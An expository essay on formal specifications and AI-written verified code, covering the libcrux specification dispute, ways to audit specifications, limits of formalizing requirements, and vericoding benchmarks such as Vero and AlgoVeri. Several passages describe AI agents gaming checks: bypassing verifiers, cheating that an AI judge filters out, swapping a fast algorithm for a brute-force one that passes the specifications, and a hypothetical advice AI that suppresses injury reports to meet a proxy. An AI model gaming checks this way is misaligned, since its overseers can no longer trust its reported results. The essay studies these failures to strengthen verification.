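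Agents do much worse when nobody tells them which properties matter. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues asked three agents to translate 452 Python programs into Lean and write theorems about what the programs do. They scored each agent on how much of a set of reference theorems its own theorems covered, and none scored above 0.11 out of 1. An AI judge produced these scores, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of five people (a correlation of 0.70), but the gap is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

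An agent in this position can prove true statements that rule out almost nothing. GitHub Next warns about this "vibe verification" in *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for checking code that agents write: "A green checkmark on the wrong spec is worse than no checkmark."

### The libcrux dispute

Human experts get specifications wrong too. In February 2026, two companies argued publicly about libcrux, a cryptography library written in Rust. Its developer, the French company Cryspen, verifies parts of it with machine-checked proofs.

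The security consultancy Symbolic Software began the dispute on 5 February by publishing five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries, in code that the proofs didn't cover. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also pointed out that libcrux is young and only partly verified, and that its documentation lists which properties Cryspen has proved for each part. On this view the proofs had worked as intended, by removing whole classes of error from the code they cover so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

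Bhargavan also volunteered that specifications can be wrong. In nine years of work on HACL*, an earlier verified library, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to correct the verified code as well as the proofs.

Symbolic Software addressed Bhargavan's claim about the verified code in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. It reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

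One of them is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM squeezes numbers between 0 and 3328 into *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand a number *y*, it multiplies by 3329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder, and half the divisor here is $2^{d-1}$. The libcrux specification added 1664 instead:

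$$\text{standard: } \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor \qquad \text{libcrux specification: } \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 1664}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the opposite operation, which divides by 3329. With one-bit numbers, the specification expands 0 to 832, but the correct result is 0.

The other error was a missing conversion step in the encryption formula. Symbolic Software compares the result to adding a signal's frequencies to the signal itself. It also found a false lemma, or intermediate claim in a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

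For both formulas, the running code was right and the specification was wrong. The proofs connecting the two would have failed, but the library's build settings accepted them without checking. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting or script that switched on full checking of the slowest modules, which include the one with the false lemma.

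Bhargavan's post predates these findings, so it doesn't address them. In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) described another wrong specification, this time in libcrux's digital signature code, and two flaws in the running code. Cryspen fixed the two flaws in March and credited the finder.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper about Cryspen from Symbolic Software, lists thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, which fits Bhargavan's point that bugs mostly turn up outside the verified parts, but four were in specifications and proofs. Anyone can check this count, though Symbolic Software sells security services and wrote about Cryspen with open hostility, accusing it of blocking the firm's account and later adopting its fixes. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography library, with differences in how well each project documents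 and runs its proofs.

The two wrong formulas did no harm to users, because the running code didn't follow them. An AI working only from the libcrux specification would have written a program that expands 0 into 832, and could have proved that the program met the specification.

### Auditing a specification written by someone else

As AI gets better at producing proofs, trust in a verified artifact depends more on its specification. For the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the kernel checks. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which people have to get right. That is about 250 lines of proof for each line people have to get right, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read.

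In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, Ammann calls for tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Several methods for doing this already exist.

The simplest way to check a specification is to run it on a case whose answer is obvious. For example, expanding 0 in the ML-KEM specification would have immediately revealed the wrong constant.

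A reviewer can also corrupt a right answer and check whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri describes a tool that does this automatically, and a case in which it did better than experts. GPT-4 had written a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But it didn't require the shared elements to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty result would pass. The method depends on choosing corruptions that resemble real mistakes.

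Differing cases are useful for people who can't read logic. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several programs for the same request, then asks the user about inputs on which the programs give different answers. For the shared-elements request, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps the repeat. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with this help. The study was small and used benchmark problems. The method fails when all the programs misread the request in the same way, because their answers then don't differ.

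A verifier can sometimes prove that no program could meet the specification, which exposes a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. For example, no program can meet the lookup specification that doesn't allow −1, because every output breaks the rule when the number isn't in the list. *PDD Kit* turns contradictions like this into decisions for the people who wrote the request. They state what they want in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens," and two reviewers must approve it. The tool translates whatever it can into Verus and covers the rest with tests. GitHub Next has not yet published measurements of how well this works.

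Contradictions among the assumptions are more dangerous, because they make the check easier to pass. If a precondition requires the numbers in a list to increase at every step and also requires one of them to appear twice, no list qualifies, so every program meets the specification. A false assumption about the hardware or a software library can have a similar effect. Symbolic Software found such an error in the signature code, where a wrong description of how a processor instruction multiplies numbers undermined the proofs that relied on it. An auditor can guard against an impossible precondition by asking for an input that satisfies it.

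None of these methods will produce a requirement that the user never thought of or can't put into words. Ammann's thesis lists drawing out such requirements, including knowledge spread across several people, as a separate aim. It also raises the problem of who should decide. A user can settle what "remove duplicates" means for their own list, but a specification for balancing a power grid sets acceptable risks for everyone connected to it. Ammann wants the programme to study how the people affected could deliberate about those choices.

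## Knowledge and requirements that resist being written down

Some requirements are hard to specify even with good tools for auditing drafts. People may judge a product reliably without being able to explain how. They may rely on words, such as "harm", whose meaning doesn't settle every future case. Or what they want may change, sometimes because of the product they asked for. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for another.

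### Skills that people can't explain

Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they keep their balance, and some explain it wrongly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge, and in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he argues that people use a skill by relying on details while attending to something else. A batsman, for example, watches the ball and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead.

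Polanyi cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon expected the shock when they saw those syllables, but could not correctly identify them when asked. Recognizing a face is similar. British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others.

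Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they can't explain. The teacher points to examples, and the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't put into words.

Polanyi also accepts that other people can sometimes fill in what a skilled person can't explain. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and people could notice the shock syllables once experimenters had pointed them out. An AI might uncover some tacit rules in the same way.

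Tacit knowledge also matters much less when only the producer needs it. Nobody has to explain balance to check that a robot stayed on its bicycle for ten minutes. Verification is harder when judging the result requires tacit knowledge. For example, a program that draws suspects would have to produce a picture that resembles the person the witness saw, and only the witness can recognize the resemblance.

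The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that software depends heavily on tacit knowledge. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a team that had written a successful compiler and a second team that wanted to extend it. The second team had the annotated code, long discussions of the design, and advice from the original programmers. But in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities described at length in the documents and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers saw this instantly. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's help, and after about ten years a mass of additions had made the original structure useless.

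Naur concludes that programmers hold a "theory" of their program. They can explain how the program corresponds to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it. Naur calls a program dead once the team with this understanding has dissolved, even if the program still runs. He considers it impossible to recover the theory from documents alone.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from two cases. In the compiler case, the documents did describe the facilities the second team overlooked, so a more thorough reader might have done better. The case better supports the narrower point that programmers can often make a change in several ways that all behave correctly, although only some fit the design. A checker that examines only behaviour will also accept the ones that don't fit.

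### Checking without a definition

People can often supply examples of things that nobody can write a definition for. Nobody knows how to write a formula that determines from the colours of a million pixels whether a picture shows a dog, but people can label thousands of pictures, and engineers can test a program on them.

The check then gives a statistical estimate instead of a proof about every input. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence:

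$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A program that passes 3,000 random tests without a failure probably fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion cases would take about three billion such tests.

The estimate also applies only to cases like those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If other drivers then become more aggressive around such cars, the test record no longer predicts the car's safety. An AI that has seen the test examples can also learn to pass them without learning the skill they test.

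People often find it easier to compare options than to score them. Reward learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from data such as their choices, can use these comparisons. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, in any amount, can't identify a person's preferences uniquely. For example, suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit these choices, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. But with the first set of scores, the person would choose a guaranteed coffee over a coin toss between tea and water, while with the second they would choose the coin toss.

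Engineers can also build a trained network into a formal specification, so that "pedestrian" means whatever the network classifies as one. A proof could then show that a car never drives into anything with that label. If the network fails to recognize someone in a Halloween costume, the proof still holds, but the car may hit them.

All these methods make it possible to check work that depends on tacit judgment, but none gives the guarantee that a good definition would.

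### Words that leave cases open

Even if an AI could imitate human judgment perfectly, some cases would have no answer to imitate because people haven't decided them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this problem in 1945 while arguing that observers can't conclusively verify most statements about the world. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example, "There is a cat next door." A person can look at the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, nothing about how people have used the word "cat" would determine whether it was a cat.

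Waismann called this property open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. A definition like this can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise. For example, "mother" seemed clear until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child.

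In Waismann's view, mathematical concepts differ from empirical ones. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains that an inductive definition fully settles what a natural number is. Such complete definitions are a large part of why software specifications can be so exact. "The first position at which the number occurs in the list" contains only mathematical terms, unlike "the drone never harms anyone".

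Philosophers dispute parts of Waismann's account. Many hold that science can settle the boundaries of natural substances like gold, which has a definite atomic number. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* objects that Waismann doesn't clearly separate questions about meaning from questions about what people can know. Neither point helps much with "harm" or "reasonable", which don't name natural substances.

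### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) illustrates the problem in law with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it isn't clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

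A programmer might want to define "vehicle". Hart considers defining it as something that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. Under this definition, the rule would ban a child's electric toy car from the park and allow bicycles. The definition gives an answer in every case, but nobody chose those answers with the park in mind.

Adding clauses doesn't solve the problem, because each new clause uses general words that may themselves need interpretation. Hart makes this argument in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). If the park's managers exempt "toys", they will have to decide whether an electric scooter is a toy.

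The deeper reason is that the managers' aim is itself incomplete. They have decided that quiet matters more than letting people drive through the park. If they never thought about electric toy cars, they haven't decided whether quiet also matters more than children's play, so there is no decision for a clause to record. A drafter who covers such cases anyway settles them, in Hart's words, "in advance, but also in the dark".

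The legal duty to take reasonable care is hard to write down as a set of rules. Drivers usually meet it at a crossing by stopping, looking and listening. But looking may not reveal the danger, and stopping may be wrong if a passenger is bleeding to death. The law requires precautions that prevent serious harm without sacrificing too much else. How much is too much depends on what is at stake, and people can't list every combination of circumstances beforehand.

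Even core cases can be doubtful. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, gave the example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial (recounted in Schauer, 2008). The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably had no objection to memorials.

Legal systems deal with requirements that are hard to write down in advance by postponing some decisions. A legislature may require "safe systems of work" and let an agency define them for each industry, or leave courts to judge afterward what was reasonable. An artifact that engineers check once, before use, can't postpone a decision unless it is designed to stop and ask a person. Otherwise its author has to choose a single reading of the requirement to cover all cases, which is one reason separate teams can code the same statute differently.

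### Harmful advice and failing proxies

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the user and the world, so a full specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People would still disagree about whether some users had been harmed.

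An obvious shortcut is to use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Suppose the specification requires that fewer than one user in 10,000 reports an injury within a week of receiving advice. Among human advisers, a low rate of reported injuries probably indicates good advice. But an AI that searches for any way to meet the limit might find advice that causes harm only after a month, or that discourages users from reporting injuries.

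This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy can work well in ordinary circumstances because nobody is trying to separate it from what it stands for. Strong optimization searches through unusual cases, where the two are more likely to differ.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the pressure to exploit a proxy by excluding requirements that a system could always satisfy a little better, such as "minimize reported injuries". Once a system fully meets a limit, the requirement gives it no incentive to optimize further. This doesn't help if the easiest way to reach the limit already exploits the gap between the proxy and real harm.

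Their paper ranks specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Formal logic in which trained networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
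| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety in a comprehensive sense |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in every situation |

The packet filters and the docking program are at level 3 because their rules cover a few measurable things. Labelled pictures and judging panels belong near the bottom of the scale, and the network that defines "pedestrian" is at level 4. If Hart is right, no author, however capable, can reach level 7, because people haven't yet decided what they want in every situation.

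### Forbidding a few things instead

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the safety specification can list the states a system must never enter in a particular setting, without having to describe human preferences. Engineers can specify useful performance separately. For the docking, the craft has to reach the station without leaving the safe region, and writing that down doesn't require a general theory of harm.

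Hart's chapter helps explain when prohibitions work. A rule against killing succeeds, although people kill in very different circumstances, because few circumstances change our view of killing and the exceptions, like self-defence, are easy to describe. Prohibitions work best for events that are easy to identify and bad almost whatever else is happening, such as a collision with a space station. Judging whether speech is offensive or misleading depends much more on context.

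People can also create clear categories by convention. A country can choose either side of the road for driving, as long as drivers can recognize which side it is. Computers contain many categories of this kind, such as valid and invalid passwords. Dalrymple and colleagues list a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials among the easier targets for proof.

A conservative specification forbids some harmless things in order to exclude every harmful one. Ammann illustrates this with machines that make DNA to order. Predicting how ill a virus would make someone is extremely hard. A checker could instead compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies, and that a full screening system is beyond current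 capabilities.

The rule doesn't use the word "harm", but someone still had to decide which harms it should cover. A virus that destroys wheat might pass, because it can't enter human cells. Conservative rules err mostly in the direction their authors chose, which is an improvement, but they can't cover a danger the authors left out.

Engineers can also state a requirement for a whole system when they can't state one for each of its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car never touches another object while moving" is fairly easy to define from positions and speeds. Proving it is harder, because the proof must account for every error the recognition software might make.

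Dalrymple and colleagues add that other approaches to AI safety also need some account of what counts as safe. A written specification at least lets other people inspect that account and object to it. This is a fair answer to critics who treat the problem as peculiar to formal methods, but it doesn't make the problem easier. Ammann considers guaranteed-safe methods a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open. Forbidding particular states avoids open texture for many machines and much software, where a few measurable quantities capture the danger, but it only reduces the problem for advice, care or persuasion.

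### Requirements that keep moving

A specification can be accurate when someone approves it and wrong a year later. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large programs at IBM, proposed several laws of software evolution, beginning in the 1970s. Under his first law, a program that serves a real-world activity becomes steadily less useful unless people keep adapting it. Under another, such a program grows more complex with each change unless someone works to simplify it.

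Lehman distinguished these programs from ones that a fixed specification fully defines. The correct result of sorting a list doesn't change, but a payroll program has to keep up with tax law, company mergers and user requests. Using the program also gives people new ideas. Naur agrees and adds that programmers can't solve the problem by building in flexibility, because each flexible feature costs money and may never be useful.

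Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a more radical version of the problem in a 1973 article on public planning. They argued that some problems, which they called wicked, have no definite statement for a solution to satisfy, whereas people can at least say what they want from a payroll program this year. Someone who sets out to reduce poverty has to decide whether it comes from low wages, poor schooling, bad health or something else. Each answer suggests a different programme, and trying one changes how people see the problem. Planners also never reach a point where they can show that they have solved a wicked problem.

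Proofs make changes take more work, because a small edit can break a fact that many other proofs rely on. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported how much work changes took for seL4, a small operating-system kernel they had proved correct. Local optimizations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of one person's work to verify. But a change to how the kernel handles permission to reply to a message took about a year of one person's work, or 17 percent of the original proof effort, although it affected less than 5 percent of the code. It broke assumptions used in proofs throughout the kernel.

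People wrote most of those proofs by hand, and AI should make repairing them much less work. The Google DeepMind system that verified Signal's code already writes millions of lines of proof, and an AI can retry a repair until the proof assistant accepts it. Naur advised teams to throw away a dead program and solve the problem from scratch, which was hard to do when programs took years to write. It becomes more practical if an AI can regenerate both the program and its proof from a revised specification.

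But a new requirement needs a new specification, and somebody has to read and approve it. AI can draft the revision and point out what changed, but if nobody remembers why the old specification excluded certain cases, the reviewers may approve removing a condition that was protecting them. Naur's warning about lost understanding then applies to the specification, even if nobody needs to understand the code.

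This happens less often when a specification lists prohibitions separately from functions. Users of a messaging app often ask for new features but rarely stop wanting their messages kept private, so engineers can keep most of the security requirements while the rest of the specification changes. Prohibitions still go out of date, though more slowly than lists of features. For example, a docking specification for a small satellite would need revising for a large station.

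When a program's features change, AI repair and stable prohibitions can greatly reduce the work of keeping its specification current, although people still have to notice when it is out of date. They help much less with wicked problems. A city could require that its anti-poverty programme never cut anyone's benefits by more than a fixed amount, and a checker could enforce that rule. But people would still argue about whether the programme reduces poverty, partly over the evidence and partly over what poverty is.

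## Programs and theorems delivered with proofs

Software and mathematics avoid many of these difficulties, because people can often say exactly what they want from a sorting routine or a theorem. AI systems can now write many short programs together with proofs that a computer checks, and they have begun to do the same for larger programs and for open problems in mathematics. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the AI proved matches what people wanted.

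### One function, from specification to accepted proof

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI write both a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The word plays on "vibe coding", in which an AI writes code from a description in ordinary language, without proofs.

In their procedure, the AI receives a file containing the specification, with gaps where the code and the proof should go. It fills the gaps, and a script copies its text into the original file, so the specification stays unchanged. The script searches the text for known ways of bypassing the check and then runs the verifier. If either step finds a problem, the AI receives the error message and tries again. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

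A bank-account example from Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, is small enough to follow through the loop. The program keeps a ledger of accounts and needs three functions: one creates an account, one reports whether an account exists, and one looks up a balance. The specification says that a new account has a balance of zero. For every account number *a* and every ledger *L*:

$$\text{exists}(a, L) = \text{false} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{balance}(a, \text{create}(a, L)) = 0$$

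Suppose the ledger is a list of entries, each with an account number and a balance. In the AI's first draft, *create* adds an entry with a balance of zero to the front of the list, and *balance* reads from the front until it finds the right account number. But *balance* also skips entries with a balance of zero, perhaps assuming that those accounts are closed.

The draft proof replaces each function with its definition and simplifies. Lean gets partway and prints what remains to be proved, which is that account *a* already had a balance of zero in the old ledger. That is impossible, because *a* wasn't in the old ledger. The message therefore points to a mistake in the code, which changing the proof can't fix.

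The AI removes the skipping and submits again. *balance* now reads the new entry first, so the proof takes one step and Lean's kernel accepts it. Lean also compiles files that contain a placeholder instead of a proof, so the script must then check that none are left.

The AI could also have put the new entry at the end of the list. That program would be just as correct, but its proof would have to show that *balance* passes every old entry without finding a match. This is usually done by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for an empty list and that it still holds whenever the list gets one entry longer. An AI that writes both the code and the proof can avoid this work by choosing code that is easy to reason about.

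This specification is too loose on its own. A *create* function that deletes everyone else's account satisfies it. So does any program whose *exists* function always returns "yes", because the condition on the left is then never true. Ye and colleagues therefore constrained each function with several specifications, and Vero has 2,705 specifications for 743 functions.

### Solvers and proof assistants

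Dafny and Verus leave most of the proving to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. For the bank account, Dafny would have the solver look for a ledger and an account number where the account doesn't exist yet and its balance after creation isn't zero. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the function is correct for every ledger. It may instead find a counterexample or stop without an answer. The programmer helps by writing hints, such as an invariant for each loop, and the solver fills in the steps between them.

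In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author has to supply more of the argument. The author writes it as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on this list" or "simplify". A tactic may do a lot of searching itself, but the author has to choose the right tactics in the right order, and often has to know the names of theorems others have already proved.

The solver is convenient, but the programmer has to trust it, and it is a large program, whereas Lean's kernel is small. Solver-based proofs can also break easily. Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used solver Z3, started Lean in 2013. According to slides from Lean's developers (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft find thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle, because a minor edit to the code could stop the solver from finding the proof again.

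For an AI, the solver's help makes a large difference. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) examines where models get stuck. In Dafny, models can usually write valid code, so they spend their attempts on the logic. Verus programs are written in Rust, which has strict memory rules, and models often fail to write anything that parses. In Lean, models struggle to find the right proof steps and sometimes use tactics or theorems that don't exist.

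### Success rates from 2025 to 2026

In mid-2025, models could rarely prove even small programs correct in Lean. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports results on Verina, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks. With one try per task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of them and a successful proof for 3.6 percent.

Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in September 2025. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, 44 percent of the Verus tasks and 27 percent of the Lean tasks. Also giving the models a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, models' success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

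The gap between the languages is hard to interpret because the tasks differed. Nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks that passed the quality checks came from a collection that had no Dafny or Verus version. Bursuc and colleagues also found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy.

*AlgoVeri*, from February 2026, makes the three languages easier to compare by giving models the same 77 problems, with equivalent specifications, in each. The problems are textbook algorithms, such as inserting an item into a balanced tree or finding the maximum flow through a network. Zhao and colleagues also had an AI judge read each verified program and reject those that cheated or used a different algorithm from the one requested. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after the AI judge's check.

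| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49 → 43 | 14 → 12 | 23 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 56 → 40 | 26 → 25 | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 tries of 15 rounds | 44 → 29 | 13 → 10 | 26 → 14 |

Dafny is clearly the easiest for all three models, so the solver does give an advantage. Whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. The scores are far below those of the previous September, mainly because these algorithms are harder. For instance, to prove that a tree stays balanced, a model has to reason about the whole tree, even though each insertion changes only a few places in it.

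The repair loop helped Gemini 3 Flash nearly triple its Dafny score between its first attempt and its fifteenth repair. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving early and did better when Zhao and colleagues used the same computing power for fresh attempts instead.

*Vero* (August 2026) moved from single functions to whole repositories. Its 43 Lean projects come from real software, including cryptography, blockchain contracts and widely used Python libraries. An agent has 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification. A repository counts as solved only if all the proofs pass, because code with an unproved specification could still have a bug.

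GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its default setting solved 2 each. Part of the difference was speed, because Opus was usually still writing proofs when time ran out. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting cost about $106 per solved repository. The agents that were cheaper to run cost more per solved repository because they left so many unfinished.

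These benchmarks use different problems and give models different amounts of time, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the best model's 3.6 percent on small Lean tasks in mid-2025 is far below the 87 percent of specifications proved in real Lean projects a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then, and I expect them to solve more than 27.

### Why the hardest repositories fail

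GPT-5.5 left only 13 percent of Vero's specifications unproved, but these were mostly the hardest, and they were clustered. In ten repositories, no agent proved every specification, and these ten contain all 219 specifications that no agent proved.

One of them, Piggybank, is a blockchain program that works like a savings box. Every agent proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the same six, whether it wrote the program itself or used the one supplied. Each of the 17 describes a single operation, for example that inserting a negative amount fails. The other six describe every state the program could reach after any sequence of operations.

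In the bank example, too, some claims are about one operation, such as "A new account has a balance of zero," and others are about the bank's whole history, such as "The balances always add up to the money in the vault." To prove the second kind of claim, the AI needs an invariant that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. The claim itself may not work as the invariant, because knowing that it holds before an operation may not be enough to prove that it holds afterward. The AI then has to find a stronger statement, and the error message does not identify it.

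GPT-5.5 had to prove, for a contract that records deposits, that adding deposits one at a time gives the same result as adding them as a batch. A direct induction fails because each step depends on the records still being in a valid state after the step before. The agent instead proved five facts together, including that the records stay valid, and the induction worked.

In the repositories that agents solved, helper theorems typically make up about three-quarters of the proof text, and most of these repositories reuse the same helpers across many specifications. An agent that works on each specification separately has to rediscover the same facts every time.

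Agents also rarely reconsider their code. In one repository, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a small function that did the same thing as one supplied with the task, but in a different way. It then had to prove that the two always agree, and tried to do so in 16 scratch files. Changing its function to match the supplied one would have made the proof trivial.

When agents do use this freedom, they can end up with a worse program. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but takes 409 lines in Lean and has a complicated internal state. GPT-5.5 at both settings and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with a shorter program that tries every possible assignment, about 1.3 trillion of them for 15 workers. The replacement is easy to prove correct but too slow for practical use.

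Vero's specifications don't cover speed, so these programs pass. *AlgoVeri* uses an AI judge partly to catch such cases, but the judge's verdict is not a proof. People can also time a program on realistic inputs, which takes little effort and would have exposed the slow assignment program at once.

### Letting the AI prove the specification wrong

When an agent can't prove a specification, the specification itself may be faulty. Ye and colleagues built an audit mechanism to check for this. Each specification in Vero is a statement about any implementation of the required functions, so an agent can use Lean to prove that no implementation could satisfy it. The mechanism also accepts proofs that two or more specifications contradict each other, even if each could be satisfied alone, and proofs that the supplied program violates its own specification.

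One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text that uses "=" as padding at the end. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character in certain ranges, one of which includes "=". People had reviewed both specifications without noticing. GPT-5.5 proved the contradiction in one line by comparing the character's numerical code with the ends of the range.

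The audits found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories. Most either mistranslated something from the original software or left out a condition, such as a requirement that two lists have the same length. People checked every finding against the original source before changing anything. One of their repairs was also wrong, and a second AI auditor caught it.

The audit can show that a specification is impossible to satisfy, but not that it is too loose. If the bank account's specification were the only one, it would pass the audit, because many programs satisfy it, including the one that deletes everybody else's account.

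### Larger projects

Translation is a useful special case, because the old program already defines the right answer. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on reasoning about programs, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. A tool reads each Rocq statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation has to satisfy, so nobody had to write the specifications by hand. The AI translates the statement into Lean, another tool converts the result back into Rocq, and the AI proves that the converted statement matches the original.

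Theorem Labs had to define "matches" strictly, so the generated theorem requires the parts of the two statements to correspond one by one. A test for logical equivalence would be too weak, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. It would accept "true" as a translation of "my compiler is correct" whenever the compiler was correct.

The AI never succeeded when it had to handle more than nine earlier statements along with the new one. Theorem Labs gave it verified translations of the earlier statements and asked for one new statement at a time. The AI then translated 97 percent of the statements without help. Six very hard statements blocked most of the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the AI finished the remaining 33.

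Theorem Labs estimates that doing all this by hand would have taken about 2.75 years of work. The 15 hours don't include building the tool, which will also work on other Rocq code. The proofs run to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of Rocq source. The method applies only where a trusted original exists, because the translation would reproduce any mistake in the original and the proof would still hold.

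*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), from GitHub Next, describes a less supervised workflow in which agents study an existing codebase, write specifications and prove them in Lean with almost no human involvement. On three codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, because agents that choose their own theorems tend to miss most of the important ones, as the *VeriBench* results showed.

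The most ambitious target is the messaging app Signal. Cryspen had already helped to formally analyse parts of its design, including a method for agreeing on secret keys that Signal published in 2023. Bhargavan (2025) reports in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that the two organisations worked together on the next such feature from the start of the design through to the code.

In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a plan to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that more than 100 million people rely on that code. The organisations invited others to join, and Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, calls Signal Shot a challenge to the community.

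A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean so that people and AIs can prove theorems about the translation. De Moura argues that the obstacle is now the tools' readiness, not the AI's ability, and cites an AI that had already rewritten a compression library in Lean and proved it correct. According to Tegmark (2026), people on the project write the specifications, agents write the proofs, and Lean checks them. People also review the proofs, because a correct proof can still be slow to check or hard to maintain.

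The millions of lines of proof that Google DeepMind's system has written for Signal's code make de Moura's view of AI's ability look reasonable.

### Theorems as artifacts

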